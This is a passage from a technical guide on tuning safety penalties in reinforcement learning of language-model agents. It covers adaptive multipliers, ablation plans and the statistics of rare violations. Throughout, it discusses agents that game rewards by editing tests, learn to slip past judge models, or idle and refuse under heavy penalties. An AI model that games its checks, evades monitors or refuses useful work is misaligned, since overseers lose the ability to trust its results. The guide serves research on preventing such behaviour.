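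The multiplier can handle this in principle because its update is linear, so the errors cancel over many batches and λ drifts in the right direction. But with η = 4 and a true rate of 0.2%, λ rises by an average of only 0.004 per update and takes about 125 updates to move from 0.5 to 1. Raising η to 400 speeds up the drift, but λ then jumps by 1.16 after a batch with one violation and falls by 0.4 after each clean batch.

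A low limit also makes λ rise much faster than it falls. λ can fall by at most ηL per update, which is 0.004 with η = 4. If the agent discovers a loophole and uses it in 20% of rollouts for ten updates, λ rises by about 8. It then takes nearly 2,000 updates without any violations to fall back, several times the length of the 400-step coding runs discussed earlier. In the meantime, λ may be high enough to make idling attractive.

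With a fixed penalty, a 0.1% threshold stops working because any batch that contains a violation exceeds it. The method is then equivalent to subtracting λ for every violation, so accidents during careful work are penalised too. Calculating λ from a sample of answers, as Chittepu and colleagues do, has a similar weakness, because λ is 0 if the sample happens to contain no violations.

False alarms can make a low limit impossible to meet. One judge tested on the coding loophole flags 3.5% of innocent rollouts, so even an agent that works honestly will have a measured violation rate of at least about 3.5%. Under a 0.1% limit, λ then rises until the agent finds something that the judge doesn't flag, which may be doing nothing. Missed violations make the measured rate too low. If the detector catches a tenth of violations and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.1% means a true rate of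 1%.

One remedy is to apply the limit only to tasks where violations are possible. If 1% of tasks have editable tests, an overall limit of 0.1% corresponds to 10% on those tasks. A separate batch of 256 rollouts on such tasks can measure a 10% rate to within about two percentage points. The designer has to collect enough of these tasks, but each batch then gives a usable estimate of the violation rate for updating the multiplier.

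### Averaging, delay and oscillation

The other obvious remedy is to average over many batches, which is why Dai and colleagues kept a moving average of the cost. But a rate this low takes around 100 batches to measure with any precision, so the average always lags behind the agent's current behavior.

In the loophole example, if λ is updated using an average over the last 100 batches, it rises by 0.4 instead of 8 after the ten bad updates, which may be too little to stop the agent. If the agent does stop, those ten batches remain in the average, so λ keeps rising for about 100 more updates and ends up almost as high as it would have without averaging.

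Even without an average, the multiplier reacts late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the ordinary update is integral control, since λ is the sum of all past excesses. A thermostat that worked this way would keep heating a warm room because the room had been cold for so long. λ overshoots, the agent becomes too cautious, λ falls too far, and violations return.

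Stooke and colleagues add two terms used in industrial controllers. If e is the latest excess, V̂ − L, their approach is essentially

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I × (sum of past e) + K_D × (change in e))

The K_P term responds to the current excess and falls to zero when the excess does. The K_D term raises λ while violations are increasing, before the sum has had time to grow. Adding these terms reduced oscillation and overshoot in simulated robot tasks, and reportedly made the method less sensitive to its settings.

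Others disagree about the settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which proposes a rival controller, lowered K_D from 1 to 0.001 on a task where a simulated car pushes a box, and the violation rate rose from 51% to 99.8%. On a second task, the rate was close to 100% at every value tested. But a large K_D makes the multiplier react to noise, according to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks. When violations are rare, almost every change between batches is noise. A single violation raises the measured rate by 0.39 percentage points and the next clean batch lowers it again, so K_D would push λ up and then down for no reason.

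When the limit is tight and the agent starts out unsafe, the sum of past excesses grows too quickly. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces it with a weighted average that gives older excesses gradually less weight. This limits the overshoot, but once the excess disappears, the average and λ both fall to zero. To hold λ at 1 with K_P + K_I = 4, violations would have to stay 25 percentage points above the limit. A designer who wants the limit met therefore has to use very large values of K_P or K_I, or keep some of the ordinary sum.

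All these controllers also assume that raising λ lowers violations. This is true of the best policy for each λ, but training may not find that policy. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) tested five weights from 100 to 1,000 on a control task, with only one seed, and found no steady improvement in how often the agent met its constraint. If a detector flags honest work more often than cheating, raising λ increases violations, and the controller then raises λ further.

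GRPO's normalisation can also prevent the multiplier from affecting the agent's behaviour. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports a driving experiment in which the rewards were added together before being standardised. The multiplier on staying within the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the car still missed its target. When each reward was standardised separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps.

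### Multiplying by a safety score

Instead of subtracting a penalty, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply. They describe the safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward for an answer is

r = h × s

The helpfulness score h and the safety score s both range from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy has s = 1, a severe violation has s = 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. A severely unsafe answer therefore gets zero reward, however helpful it is.

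A user might ask for something that could help with either a fireworks display or a bomb. Detailed instructions might have h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would earn 0.1. A refusal that also points to safety standards and professional training, with h = 0.4 and s = 1, would earn 0.4. Because the helpfulness score includes this indirect help, training favors it over a bare refusal.

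The reward can be written as a subtraction, h − h(1 − s), so the penalty grows with the helpfulness of the unsafe answer. The penalty always cancels the gain from a severe violation and never takes the reward below zero. The conditioned length reward in GDPO follows the same principle.

However, the partial scores bring back a trade-off. If the detailed instructions were borderline, with s = 0.5, they would earn 0.45, more than the helpful refusal. The break-even safety score is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, so the trade-off now depends on how graders score borderline answers, as it depended on λ before.

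Multiplication also can't compensate for an unreliable detector. On a bug that the coding agent can't fix, a cheat that goes unnoticed one time in ten earns 0.1 on average, while an honest failure earns 0. With a subtracted penalty, the designer could raise λ until cheating earned less than failing honestly, but a multiplied reward can't go below zero. Unsafe answers and useless ones also get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from a group of answers unless at least one is both safe and useful. To make such answers more likely, OpenAI's recipe first trains the model on demonstrations of how to choose between a direct answer, a limited safe answer and a refusal with alternatives.

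Yuan and colleagues compared the method with training that rewards correct refusals, using two models that otherwise had the same training. They tested both models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers per prompt. The model trained with the new method gave safer answers to prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, and the two models were similarly safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. The new method also made the safe answers more helpful. This is unusually direct evidence from a large company's training process, but the comparison changes the demonstrations as well as the reward, and it doesn't include a subtracted penalty. It also covers only written answers, not the actions of agents.

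A harsher kind of multiplication did badly in the driving experiment. The reward was a score for progress and comfort multiplied by four yes-or-no safety checks, so a single failure reduced it to zero. The finished models, all with 3 billion parameters, received this same combined score in testing:

| Training | Real scenes | Harder synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
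| Multiplied reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Best fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Learned multipliers | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Training the model directly on the test score lowered its score. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* attributes this to a lost learning signal, because once one check fails, the reward no longer depends on anything else the car does. OpenAI's partial scores should reduce that problem. Fixed weights did about as badly, so the result is stronger evidence for learned multipliers than against multiplication. The target was 99% compliance, but even with learned multipliers, the car avoided at-fault collisions in only 95.7% of real scenes and stayed within the drivable area in 92.8%.

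### The choices that remain

An adaptive multiplier replaces one number with at least three: the limit, the starting value and the step size. According to OmniSafe, a large starting value or step size can leave the agent with little task reward, while small ones can lead to violations. Dai and colleagues changed all three between rounds. They lowered the limit on average cost from 0 to −3 after the first round, raised the step size from 0.01 to 0.04, and started the multiplier at 1, 0.5 and 1 in successive rounds.

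Some designers who use an adaptive multiplier still test a range of fixed weights, which the multiplier was supposed to make unnecessary. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) put an upper bound on its adaptive multiplier and chose that bound by testing eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000. The bound was the largest weight up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalised reward. It ranged from 1 to 30 across five simulated environments, and the paper set the step size equal to it.

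It is not clear that automatic updating is worth this trouble. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as standard practice with limited empirical support.

With a fixed penalty above a threshold, the designer must choose both the threshold and λ, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the right λ depends on the task. Multiplying the reward by a safety score requires choosing the score's scale, including how severe a violation must be to score zero. Screening discards flagged rollouts and needs no weight, but it still depends on the detector's threshold. These settings need ablations, as λ does, because only a training run shows how the agent responds to a limit of 1% or a safety score of 0.5.

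## How to design an ablation of reward weights

Measuring how strongly an agent responds to the weight λ takes several training runs, and a poor plan can waste them all. The chosen weights may all lie on one side of the value where behaviour changes, or the designer may change two settings together and be unable to tell which one mattered.

### Sampling the starting model

Before any training, the designer samples rollouts from the starting model and runs all the reward code on them. Sixteen rollouts on each of 200 tasks give 3,200 rollouts, about as many as 12 training updates of 256 rollouts each. For each reward term, the designer records how often it is non-zero, its average, and how much it varies among rollouts of the same task.

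Variation within groups matters because GRPO compares a rollout only with others on the same task. Suppose all 16 of the coding agent's attempts earn the same task reward on 90 of the 200 tasks, and the detector flags 10% of innocent rollouts. About 81% of those 90 groups, or 73, will contain at least one false alarm. In more than a third of all groups, false alarms alone would then determine the update, and GRPO's normalisation would make their effect equally strong at every positive λ. A designer who finds this should improve the detector or change the normalisation before sweeping λ.

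The sample also shows whether the agent misbehaves often enough to study the penalty. If the agent edits the tests in 9% of rollouts on tasks that allow it, 3,200 such rollouts contain about 288 edits. At 0.09%, they contain about three, and the designer needs more opportunities for edits or longer runs.

Wong and colleagues calculated a related ratio over the first 20 training steps, the average size of the penalty divided by the average size of the rest of the reward. Across their detector settings, fewer runs ended in cheating or collapse when this ratio was higher (r = −0.65). The ratio is easy to estimate from the sample, but it can't replace the break-even weight. The model hardly cheats this early, so the ratio mostly measures how much honest rollouts lose to false alarms.

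### Choosing the grid

The designer can calculate the break-even weight from the agent's solve rate and the detector's error rates. For the coding agent on bugs it can't fix, that weight is 1.25 if the detector catches 90% of edits and flags 10% of innocent rollouts. If the agent fixes half of its bugs honestly, honest work earns 0.5 − 0.1λ on average. Idling earns 0 if the detector never flags it, so the upper limit on the weight is λ = 5, above which idling earns more than honest work.

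A useful grid has weights on both sides of 1.25 and of 5, such as 0, 0.15, 0.6, 2.5 and 10. The positive weights increase by a factor of about four. The arithmetic predicts that the agent will cheat at the three lowest weights, work honestly at 2.5 and idle at 10. If the agent still cheats at 2.5, one of the inputs to the arithmetic is probably wrong, and the detector's hit rate during training is a likely candidate.

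The weights are spaced multiplicatively because the estimate may be off by several times. An evenly spaced grid of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 has no weights between 0 and 2.5, where the switch from cheating to honest work should occur. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), which trains models to give shorter answers, tried penalty weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 20 and 30 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Five of the seven are within a factor of five of each other, and none are between 0 and 1 or between 5 and 20.

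The grid should include a weight of zero to show what the agent does without the term. In *ExTra*, a bonus for novel solutions worked best at a weight of 1 and did substantial harm at 5, and the run at 0 showed that the moderate bonus was better than none. When a weight divides the reward between two terms, the grid should include both extremes, where the agent receives only one of the rewards. *GrammarRL* (2026) did this and found that mixtures beat either reward alone, though the best mixture depended on the task. If the best weight is the largest or smallest in the grid, the designer should extend the grid before choosing it.

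### Controls

A sweep shows that behaviour changed along with λ. Controls help to find out why.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | Does the violation appear without a penalty? |
| Penalty logged but not applied | How do violations and detector errors change when nothing discourages them? |
| Penalty only | Can the agent avoid the penalty by doing nothing? |
| Same number of penalties, assigned at random | Does it matter which rollouts the detector flags? |
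| Environment where the violation is impossible | How well does the agent learn the task without the temptation, and what do false alarms cost? |

One run at λ = 0 with the detector switched on covers the first two rows. This run is essential because few violations under a penalty are weak evidence that the penalty works if the agent wouldn't have cheated anyway. On Wong and colleagues' easy problems, 40% of unpenalised runs never learned to cheat, so a designer with only one penalised run could easily have mistaken luck for an effect of the penalty.

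A detector may get worse because the policy changed in ways that would have happened without the penalty, or because the penalty favoured violations that the detector misses. The logged detector results help to separate these explanations. Wong and colleagues compared cheats from penalised and unpenalised runs in this way. When a judge model supplied the penalty, 29% of cheats were followed by a block of explanation, compared with 5% without the penalty.

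Training on the penalty alone is a quick way to test whether it encourages inaction. Li and Shi's theorem-proving agent stopped attempting proofs when trained this way. A penalty with this effect may still be usable, but only the task reward keeps the agent working, so a large penalty weight risks making it stop.

The random control should penalise as many rollouts as the real detector does. Wong and colleagues included a detector with 50% accuracy, made by flipping true labels at random, but it flags half of all rollouts, far more than most real detectors do. To keep the number equal, the designer can run the real detector and shuffle its flags among the 16 rollouts of each group. Every group then has as many penalties as before, but they no longer depend on behaviour. If violations fall as much as they did with the real flags, the cause is something other than deterrence, such as noisier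 updates.

Training in an environment that doesn't allow the violation gives a baseline for task success. Penalised models can exceed this baseline, as models penalised with perfect labels did in Wong and colleagues' December 2025 benchmark. Their post, *Steering RL Training*, suggests that cheating may be linked to poor reasoning more broadly, or that models without the loophole still wrote useless test functions that nobody noticed. Applying the real detector's penalty in this environment also isolates the effect of false alarms, because the detector has nothing else to flag.

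### Why changing one setting at a time can mislead

The usual ablation changes one setting and holds the rest fixed. This works only if each setting has about the same effect whatever the others are, and λ's effect varies with the other settings more than most settings' effects do.

Suppose a designer can choose a penalty weight λ of 1 or 2, and either a weak detector (which catches 70% of violations, with a 30% false-alarm rate) or a strong one (90% and 10%). On bugs the agent can't fix, cheating earns 1 − λ(d − f) more than failing honestly, where d is the detector's hit rate and f is its false-alarm rate. The table gives this difference, followed by an invented but plausible violation rate.

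| | Weak detector | Strong detector |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | +0.6; 60% | +0.2; 57% |
| λ = 2 | +0.2; 58% | −0.6; 4% |

With the weak detector and λ = 1, doubling the weight reduces violations by 2 points, improving the detector reduces them by 3, and doing both reduces them by 56. A designer who tests each change alone from this starting point would see little reason to make either. A designer who starts with both changes and undoes one at a time would attribute 53 points to the weight and 54 to the detector, which add up to 107, almost twice the total improvement.

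The *interaction* is the difference between the effect of λ with the strong detector and its effect with the weak one, here −53 − (−2) = −51 points. Averaging the two effects gives −27.5 points, which is far from the effect with either detector. λ can also interact with how often violations are possible and with normalisation. Wang's tenfold sweep of a bonus weight changed nothing while GRPO divided by the standard deviation, and a designer who stopped there would have concluded that the bonus was harmful at any weight.

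Interactions also occur in large training runs. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested higher numerical precision in a model's last layer. Adding it to their baseline recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But removing it from their finished recipe, which used a different loss function among other changes, made little difference to the same model. They still kept it, and it helped a larger model.

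Some published ablations vary two settings separately without testing how they interact. Bian and colleagues varied their length penalty under one normalisation method, then changed the normalisation at a single penalty strength, so the best penalty could be quite different under the other normalisation. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) has a more serious flaw. It compares penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 for faulty code and concludes that the smaller is better, but the two runs started from different fine-tuned models, which may explain the difference just as well.

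### Factorial designs

A *factorial design* includes a training run for every combination of the settings' chosen values, so it can measure interactions between settings. The number of runs grows quickly as settings are added. Four settings with two values each need 16 runs, before any are repeated with new seeds.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four components of a coding agent in eight combinations, half of the full grid. The combinations are chosen so that no pairwise interaction can distort the estimated effect of a single component, but the results can't separate the pairwise interactions from one another. If the four settings were the penalty weight, the opportunity rate, the detector and the normalisation, the designer couldn't tell an interaction between weight and opportunity rate from one between detector and normalisation.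 Since these interactions are often the reason for the experiment, a complete grid over two settings is usually a better use of eight combinations.

The grid also needs conditions in which the outcome can change. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tested three possible mechanisms of contamination in all eight combinations. Contamination was 0% in all four combinations that lacked one particular mechanism, so those four gave no information about how the other two interact. A penalty sweep would have the same problem if the agent never cheated at the lower opportunity rate. Running λ = 0 at both rates first would reveal this before the rest of the sweep.

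### Removing a term, changing its weight and changing its frequency

Removing a penalty tests whether it is necessary given the rest of the training setup, while changing its weight tests whether the exact size matters. A penalty can be necessary and still work equally well over a tenfold range of weights, as in the three-policy example.

*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) rewards a 9-billion-parameter model for using relevant passages from a long text and penalises it for copying irrelevant ones. With a penalty weight of 0.3, removing the reward lowered the average score from 81.3 to 72.0. With the reward in place, penalty weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 gave average scores of 78.4, 81.3 and 80.5, so setting the penalty too low reduced the score more than setting it too high. In a separate test, using the reward without the penalty made the model worse than using neither. Neither term can be judged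 alone, because the reward encourages copying and the penalty limits it to relevant passages.

Changing the frequency leaves λ where it is and alters how many tasks offer a violation opportunity. Combined with a change in weight, it can help find out why a penalty fails:

- If more opportunities reduce violations per opportunity but a larger λ does not, the agent probably saw too few penalties, or the normalisation cancelled the weight.
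- If a larger λ reduces them but more opportunities do not, the original weight was probably below the break-even value.
- If neither helps, the detector may be missing the violations, or the agent may never try the alternative.

These diagnoses need further testing. For example, more opportunities can also change the difficulty of the training tasks, and therefore the reward for cheating.

### What a remove-one table can establish

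Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, published an ablation of a reward with five terms. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to solve visual problems with the help of special tokens. Each token stands for an operation such as drawing a line or marking a region. The reward was

r = λ₁ × accuracy + λ₂ × token use + λ₃ × format − λ₄ × excess length − λ₅ × token overuse

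They then removed three of the terms, one at a time, and measured accuracy on seven kinds of visual puzzle from the BLINK benchmark.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All five terms | 51.3% |
| Without the format reward | 50.0% |
| Without the length penalty | 49.2% |
| Without the overuse penalty | 47.0% |

The best evidence that the penalties had an effect is the behaviour that accompanied these scores. Without the overuse penalty, the model produced up to 18.7 special tokens per answer, compared with an average of 4.8 in ordinary *ATLAS* answers. Without the length penalty, answers became 43.8% longer. Both changes are large and occur in exactly the behaviour that the removed penalty targets, which makes the effect hard to doubt.

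The accuracy figures are weaker evidence because Guo and colleagues report no seeds or margins of error. The 1.3-point difference for the format reward could be due to chance. They also don't list the five weights, and removing a term can't show whether halving or doubling its weight would have worked better.

They conclude that the terms are complementary, but the table can't test that claim about interactions. The three losses add up to 7.7 points, while reinforcement learning raised accuracy by only 5.3, from 46.0%. If the effects were additive, removing all three terms would leave the model at 43.6%, worse than before reinforcement learning. That may be true, but it's just as possible that the losses overlap, as in the two-by-two example.

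The explanation for the overuse is also doubtful. Guo and colleagues say that the model produced extra tokens to collect the reward for using them. But they describe that reward as requiring only a correct answer with at least one special token, so a second token earns nothing more. The overuse could also come from an extra training objective in the same runs, which reinforces the special tokens in any answer with a positive advantage. Plain GRPO, without that objective, scored 50.5% with all the penalties. Guo and colleagues didn't train plain GRPO without the overuse penalty, which would show whether the penalty mainly corrects a side effect of the extra objective.

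The results of even a well-run ablation may not hold on other tasks. Wong and colleagues removed parts of their improved probe method one at a time and found that every part helped on the medical chatbot, but two of them, easier tasks and screening, slightly increased fabrication on biographies.

### Outcomes to record

Every run, including the controls, should produce the same measurements:

- violations per opportunity, based on true labels or careful inspection instead of the training detector
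- task success, measured where the violation is impossible
- inaction, including refusals, empty answers and abandoned tasks
- the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate at several points in training
- behaviour on held-out tasks, and on variants of the violation that carried no penalty

Counting violations per opportunity keeps runs with different task mixes comparable, because the number of violations per rollout also depends on how many of the tasks make a violation possible.

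To test behaviour outside the training setup, *Steering RL Training* renames the test function to one of ten similar names during evaluation, in case the model has only memorised the name it saw in training. If an agent is penalised for editing test files, the designer would also look for shortcuts that aren't penalised, such as code that returns the expected outputs for the test cases or a configuration that skips the tests.

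Detector errors need to be measured again during training because early measurements go out of date. *Steering RL Training* reports that the judge model classified 84% of held-out answers correctly when attempted cheats counted as cheats, but its accuracy fell to about 50% during training.

Wong and colleagues count a run as failed if cheats outnumber correct answers, or if the model's solve rate falls below half of its starting value. A sweep of the weight λ should count these two failures separately. Cheating suggests that the weight is too small, and a collapse in solve rate suggests that it is too large, so a combined failure rate could be the same at both ends of the grid.

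Total reward is not a fair way to compare runs with different weights, because its definition includes λ. Suppose training with λ = 0.5 produces an agent with an average task reward of 0.9 and 0.4 violations per rollout, and training with λ = 2 produces one with 0.85 and 0.1. Their total rewards are 0.70 and 0.65, so the first agent appears better. But when both are scored with the same weight, the second agent scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.70 at λ = 0.5 and by 0.65 to 0.10 at λ = 2. Even with perfect training, the highest achievable total reward falls or stays level as λ rises. Plotting task success against violations for each run avoids the problem.

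### A plan for 600 GPU-hours

Suppose the designer tests the five weights chosen above at two opportunity rates, with editable tests in 10% or 100% of tasks, and repeats each combination with five seeds. That makes 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 runs. In *Steering RL Training*, a 200-step run of Qwen3-4B took about three hours on four H200 GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 50 runs would take about 600 GPU-hours, or a little over six days on one four-GPU machine.

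The detector can add a lot to the cost. Runs with a probe used a fifth GPU and took about three and a half hours, at roughly $60 each. At that rate, about $3.40 per GPU-hour, the basic plan would cost about $2,000. Using a probe in every run would raise the total to 875 GPU-hours and $3,000. Actual projects can cost more. Manifund's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, a funding page for the December benchmark, lists $7,025 for GPU rental and $884 for the judge model, without separating pilot runs from final ones.

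Spreading five seeds evenly over the grid is wasteful. Most monitored runs in that benchmark ended with either almost no cheating or a rate of 40–60%. Far from the transition, nearly all seeds should agree, and a fifth adds little. Close to it, some runs cheat and others don't, so many more are needed to estimate how often the penalty fails. The same 50 runs can be staged:

| Stage | Runs | GPU-hours |
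|---|---|---|
| Full grid with two seeds | 20 | 240 |
| Five new seeds for the weights just below and above the transition, at each opportunity rate | 20 | 240 |
| Controls: four runs without opportunities, four with shuffled penalties, two with the penalty only | 10 | 120 |

The designer should start with the four runs at λ = 0. If the agent doesn't learn to cheat in any of them, the other 46 runs can't show whether a penalty prevents cheating, and the environment needs changing.

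A coarse sweep with two seeds per weight can put the transition in the wrong place. If half of all runs at a weight cheat, two seeds will agree half the time, making the weight look either safe or hopeless. If the new seeds contradict the coarse result, the designer has to move the second stage to the neighbouring weight. The final comparison is also better based on the new seeds alone. The coarse runs determined, partly by luck, which weights were tested further, so including them would exaggerate the difference.

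Using the same seeds for every weight removes some noise, because runs with the same seed receive the tasks in the same order. The benefit is limited in reinforcement learning, where the policies soon diverge and produce different rollouts even on the same tasks.

### Choosing the rule before the results

With five weights, two opportunity rates and at least five outcomes, a designer can find some reason to prefer almost any λ. The rule for choosing it should therefore be on paper before the first run finishes. For the coding agent, it might be the smallest weight that meets these conditions at both opportunity rates:

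- violations in no more than 1% of opportunities, in each of the five new seeds
- task success no more than 3 percentage points below the runs without opportunities
- refusals no more than 2 points above those runs

The rule should also cover the case where no weight qualifies. Otherwise the designer will be tempted to relax whichever condition the weights came closest to meeting.

Finding no significant drop in task success doesn't satisfy the second condition, because a small experiment can easily miss a real drop. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends checking whether the whole 95% confidence interval lies within the margin. Five seeds may be too few to show this, in which case the run is inconclusive.

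Choosing the smallest weight that qualifies limits the harm to useful work, but it puts λ close to the transition. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) chose such a value, 0.33, for a length penalty. Larger weights limited the gain in performance, and smaller ones lengthened the answers without improving them further. For a safety penalty, setting the weight too low is rarely exactly as bad as setting it too high. A designer who worries more about violations can instead write down a rule that picks the middle of the qualifying range, if the grid is fine enough to include a middle value.

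The ablation also needs rules for excluding runs. Researchers may drop a run because a machine failed, but not because the agent collapsed, since collapse is one of the outcomes under study. The guide also advises reporting how many runs were excluded and giving the result with and without them.

It helps to record any changes to the plan. *The Little Scientist* (2026), an ablation of a research agent built on a language model, registered its comparisons in advance, recorded later additions as amendments and labelled those made after seeing results. An audit found bugs in the prompts of some early runs, and the paper reports that the decisions about those runs came before the analysis.

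### Do weights transfer to larger models?

Designers would like to run the sweep on a small model and use the chosen λ on a large one, but there is little direct evidence on whether the best value carries over. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, the best length-penalty weight was 2 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Two models are too few to establish a scaling rule, especially without repeated runs, but a twofold difference in λ would matter near a transition.

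For safety penalties, the arithmetic gives some reason to expect the opposite. A model that can solve more tasks honestly gains less by cheating, so its break-even weight is lower. But a stronger model may also face harder tasks, find more profitable shortcuts or produce violations that the detector misses, and each raises the weight it needs.

Research on scaling reinforcement learning is partly encouraging. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of a run and predicted the rest, in one case extrapolating from 50,000 GPU-hours to 100,000. They also tested individual changes for about 4,000 GPU-hours and continued only the stable ones to 16,000. Each 16,000-GPU-hour run used about 27 times as much compute as the 50-run plan above.

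They also found that the best method at a small budget may not be the best at a larger one. For instance, smaller batches did better early on and then fell behind. Similarly, a λ chosen from 200-step runs may be a poor choice for longer runs if violations appear only later.

Their predictions mostly extrapolate from a run of the same model and recipe, and they concern average success on mathematics and code. These averages rise smoothly, but cheating can spread suddenly in one seed and never appear in another. The rewards also contained no safety penalty, which may explain why three ways of normalising the advantage performed about equally well in their tests. When a penalty is added to the task reward, the choice of normalisation can determine whether λ has any effect.

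*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) is more relevant because it predicts the best training settings for runs with up to 100 times as much computing. However, it studies agents in environments such as the survival game Craftax, not language models. Even there, the best model size didn't grow steadily with the computing budget. Relative ratings of the agents, like those used for chess players, were much easier to predict than their average reward.

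Until someone tests whether safety penalty weights transfer between model sizes, it is safer to repeat the procedure on the larger model than to reuse the small model's weight. The designer samples the larger model, measures the detector's errors on its rollouts and recalculates the break-even weight. If the small model needed twice its break-even weight, twice the new break-even weight is a reasonable starting point. Two more runs, at a quarter of that starting weight and at four times it, check that the transition occurs where predicted.

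## Measuring rare violations and differences between runs

A selection rule such as "violations in no more than 1% of opportunities, in each of five new seeds" depends on two uncertain quantities: the violation rate of a trained model, which testers estimate from a limited number of rollouts, and how much models trained with the same settings differ. Running ten times as many rollouts on one model gives a more precise rate for that model, but no information about what the next training run would produce.

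### A clean record

If a model breaks a rule with probability p in each sample, the chance of no violations in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the answer is close to

p = 3/n

If a test of 1,130 samples finds no violations, the statistical *rule of three* puts the upper limit on the violation rate at about 0.27%, with 95% confidence. A model that breaks the rule once in every 1,000 tasks would pass such a test about a third of the time. If the detector catches only two thirds of violations, the limit rises to 0.4%.

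The evaluation in Wong and colleagues' coding benchmark uses ten answers to each of 113 held-out problems, or 1,130 answers in total. A single cheat among them would round to the starting model's cheating rate of 0.09%. If the figure comes from one cheat, its 95% interval runs from 0.002% to 0.49%. An update of 256 rollouts would then contain between 0.006 and 1.3 violations on average, so the estimate of 0.23 is only a rough guess.

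### Ten answers to one problem

Ten answers to the same problem give less information than answers to ten different problems, because a model is more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. Suppose a model cheats in 90% of its answers to 1% of problems and never on the rest. Its overall rate is 0.9%, and 1,130 independent samples would almost certainly include some cheating. But a set of 113 problems has a 32% chance of containing none that the model cheats on, and then even a thousand answers to each would include no cheating.

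The usual correction for k answers per problem is

effective samples = total samples / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how similar the answers to one problem are. It is 0 if every problem is equally tempting, and 1 if the model either always or never cheats on a given problem. For a clean record on the 113 problems:

| ρ | Effective samples | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,130 | 0.27% |
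| 0.1 | 595 | 0.50% |
| 0.3 | 305 | 0.98% |
| 1 | 113 | 2.6% |

If testing finds no violations, testers can't tell which row applies, because they need some violations to estimate ρ. They can estimate it from a model trained without the penalty, though the penalty may have changed which problems lead to violations.

The 0.27% limit holds for the average rate on those 113 problems. The correction is for predicting behaviour on new problems, which designers usually care about. If the total number of answers is fixed, one answer to each of 1,130 problems is therefore the better test.

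### Telling two low rates apart

Comparing two models takes far more samples than a clean record does. To detect a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of noticing it, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent samples. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, that is about 47,000 per model, nearly as many rollouts as a whole 200-step training run with 256 per step. The worse model would produce about 47 violations and the better one about 24. For any low rate p, detecting a halving takes roughly 47/p samples.

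In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received half as many flags as its predecessor. If both models attempted every task, the simulation was about the right size to detect a halving of a 0.1% violation rate. But somebody also has to check the flags. If the worse model committed violations in 0.1% of 47,000 samples, a judge that catches 67% of violations and flags 3.5% of innocent rollouts would produce about 32 correct flags and 1,650 false ones.

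Testing against a fixed limit seems to require fewer samples, but a test that allows no violations would reject most models whose violation rate is half the limit. Finding no violations in 3,000 samples is enough to show that a rate is below 0.1%, yet a model with a rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of passing this test.

### Runs that end in one of two ways

Even if testers measure each model precisely, the next run may turn out differently. In Wong and colleagues' December benchmark, most monitored runs ended with almost no cheating, but a few reached rates of 40–60%. The three runs penalised with 90%-accurate labels averaged 15%, but none of them was close to that rate. Only one learned to cheat, so it must have cheated about 45% of the time.

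The standard 95% confidence interval for that average, which assumes a normal distribution, runs from about −50% to 80% and so includes impossible negative values. Counting failed runs instead avoids this problem. One failure in three runs is compatible with a failure probability anywhere from 1% to 91%.

If a quarter of runs fail, three seeds show no failure 42% of the time, since 0.75³ = 0.42. Eleven seeds are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The calculation behind the rule of three also works for runs, except that 3/n is too crude for small n and the exact formula is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

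| Seeds, all without a failure | Highest plausible share of failing runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

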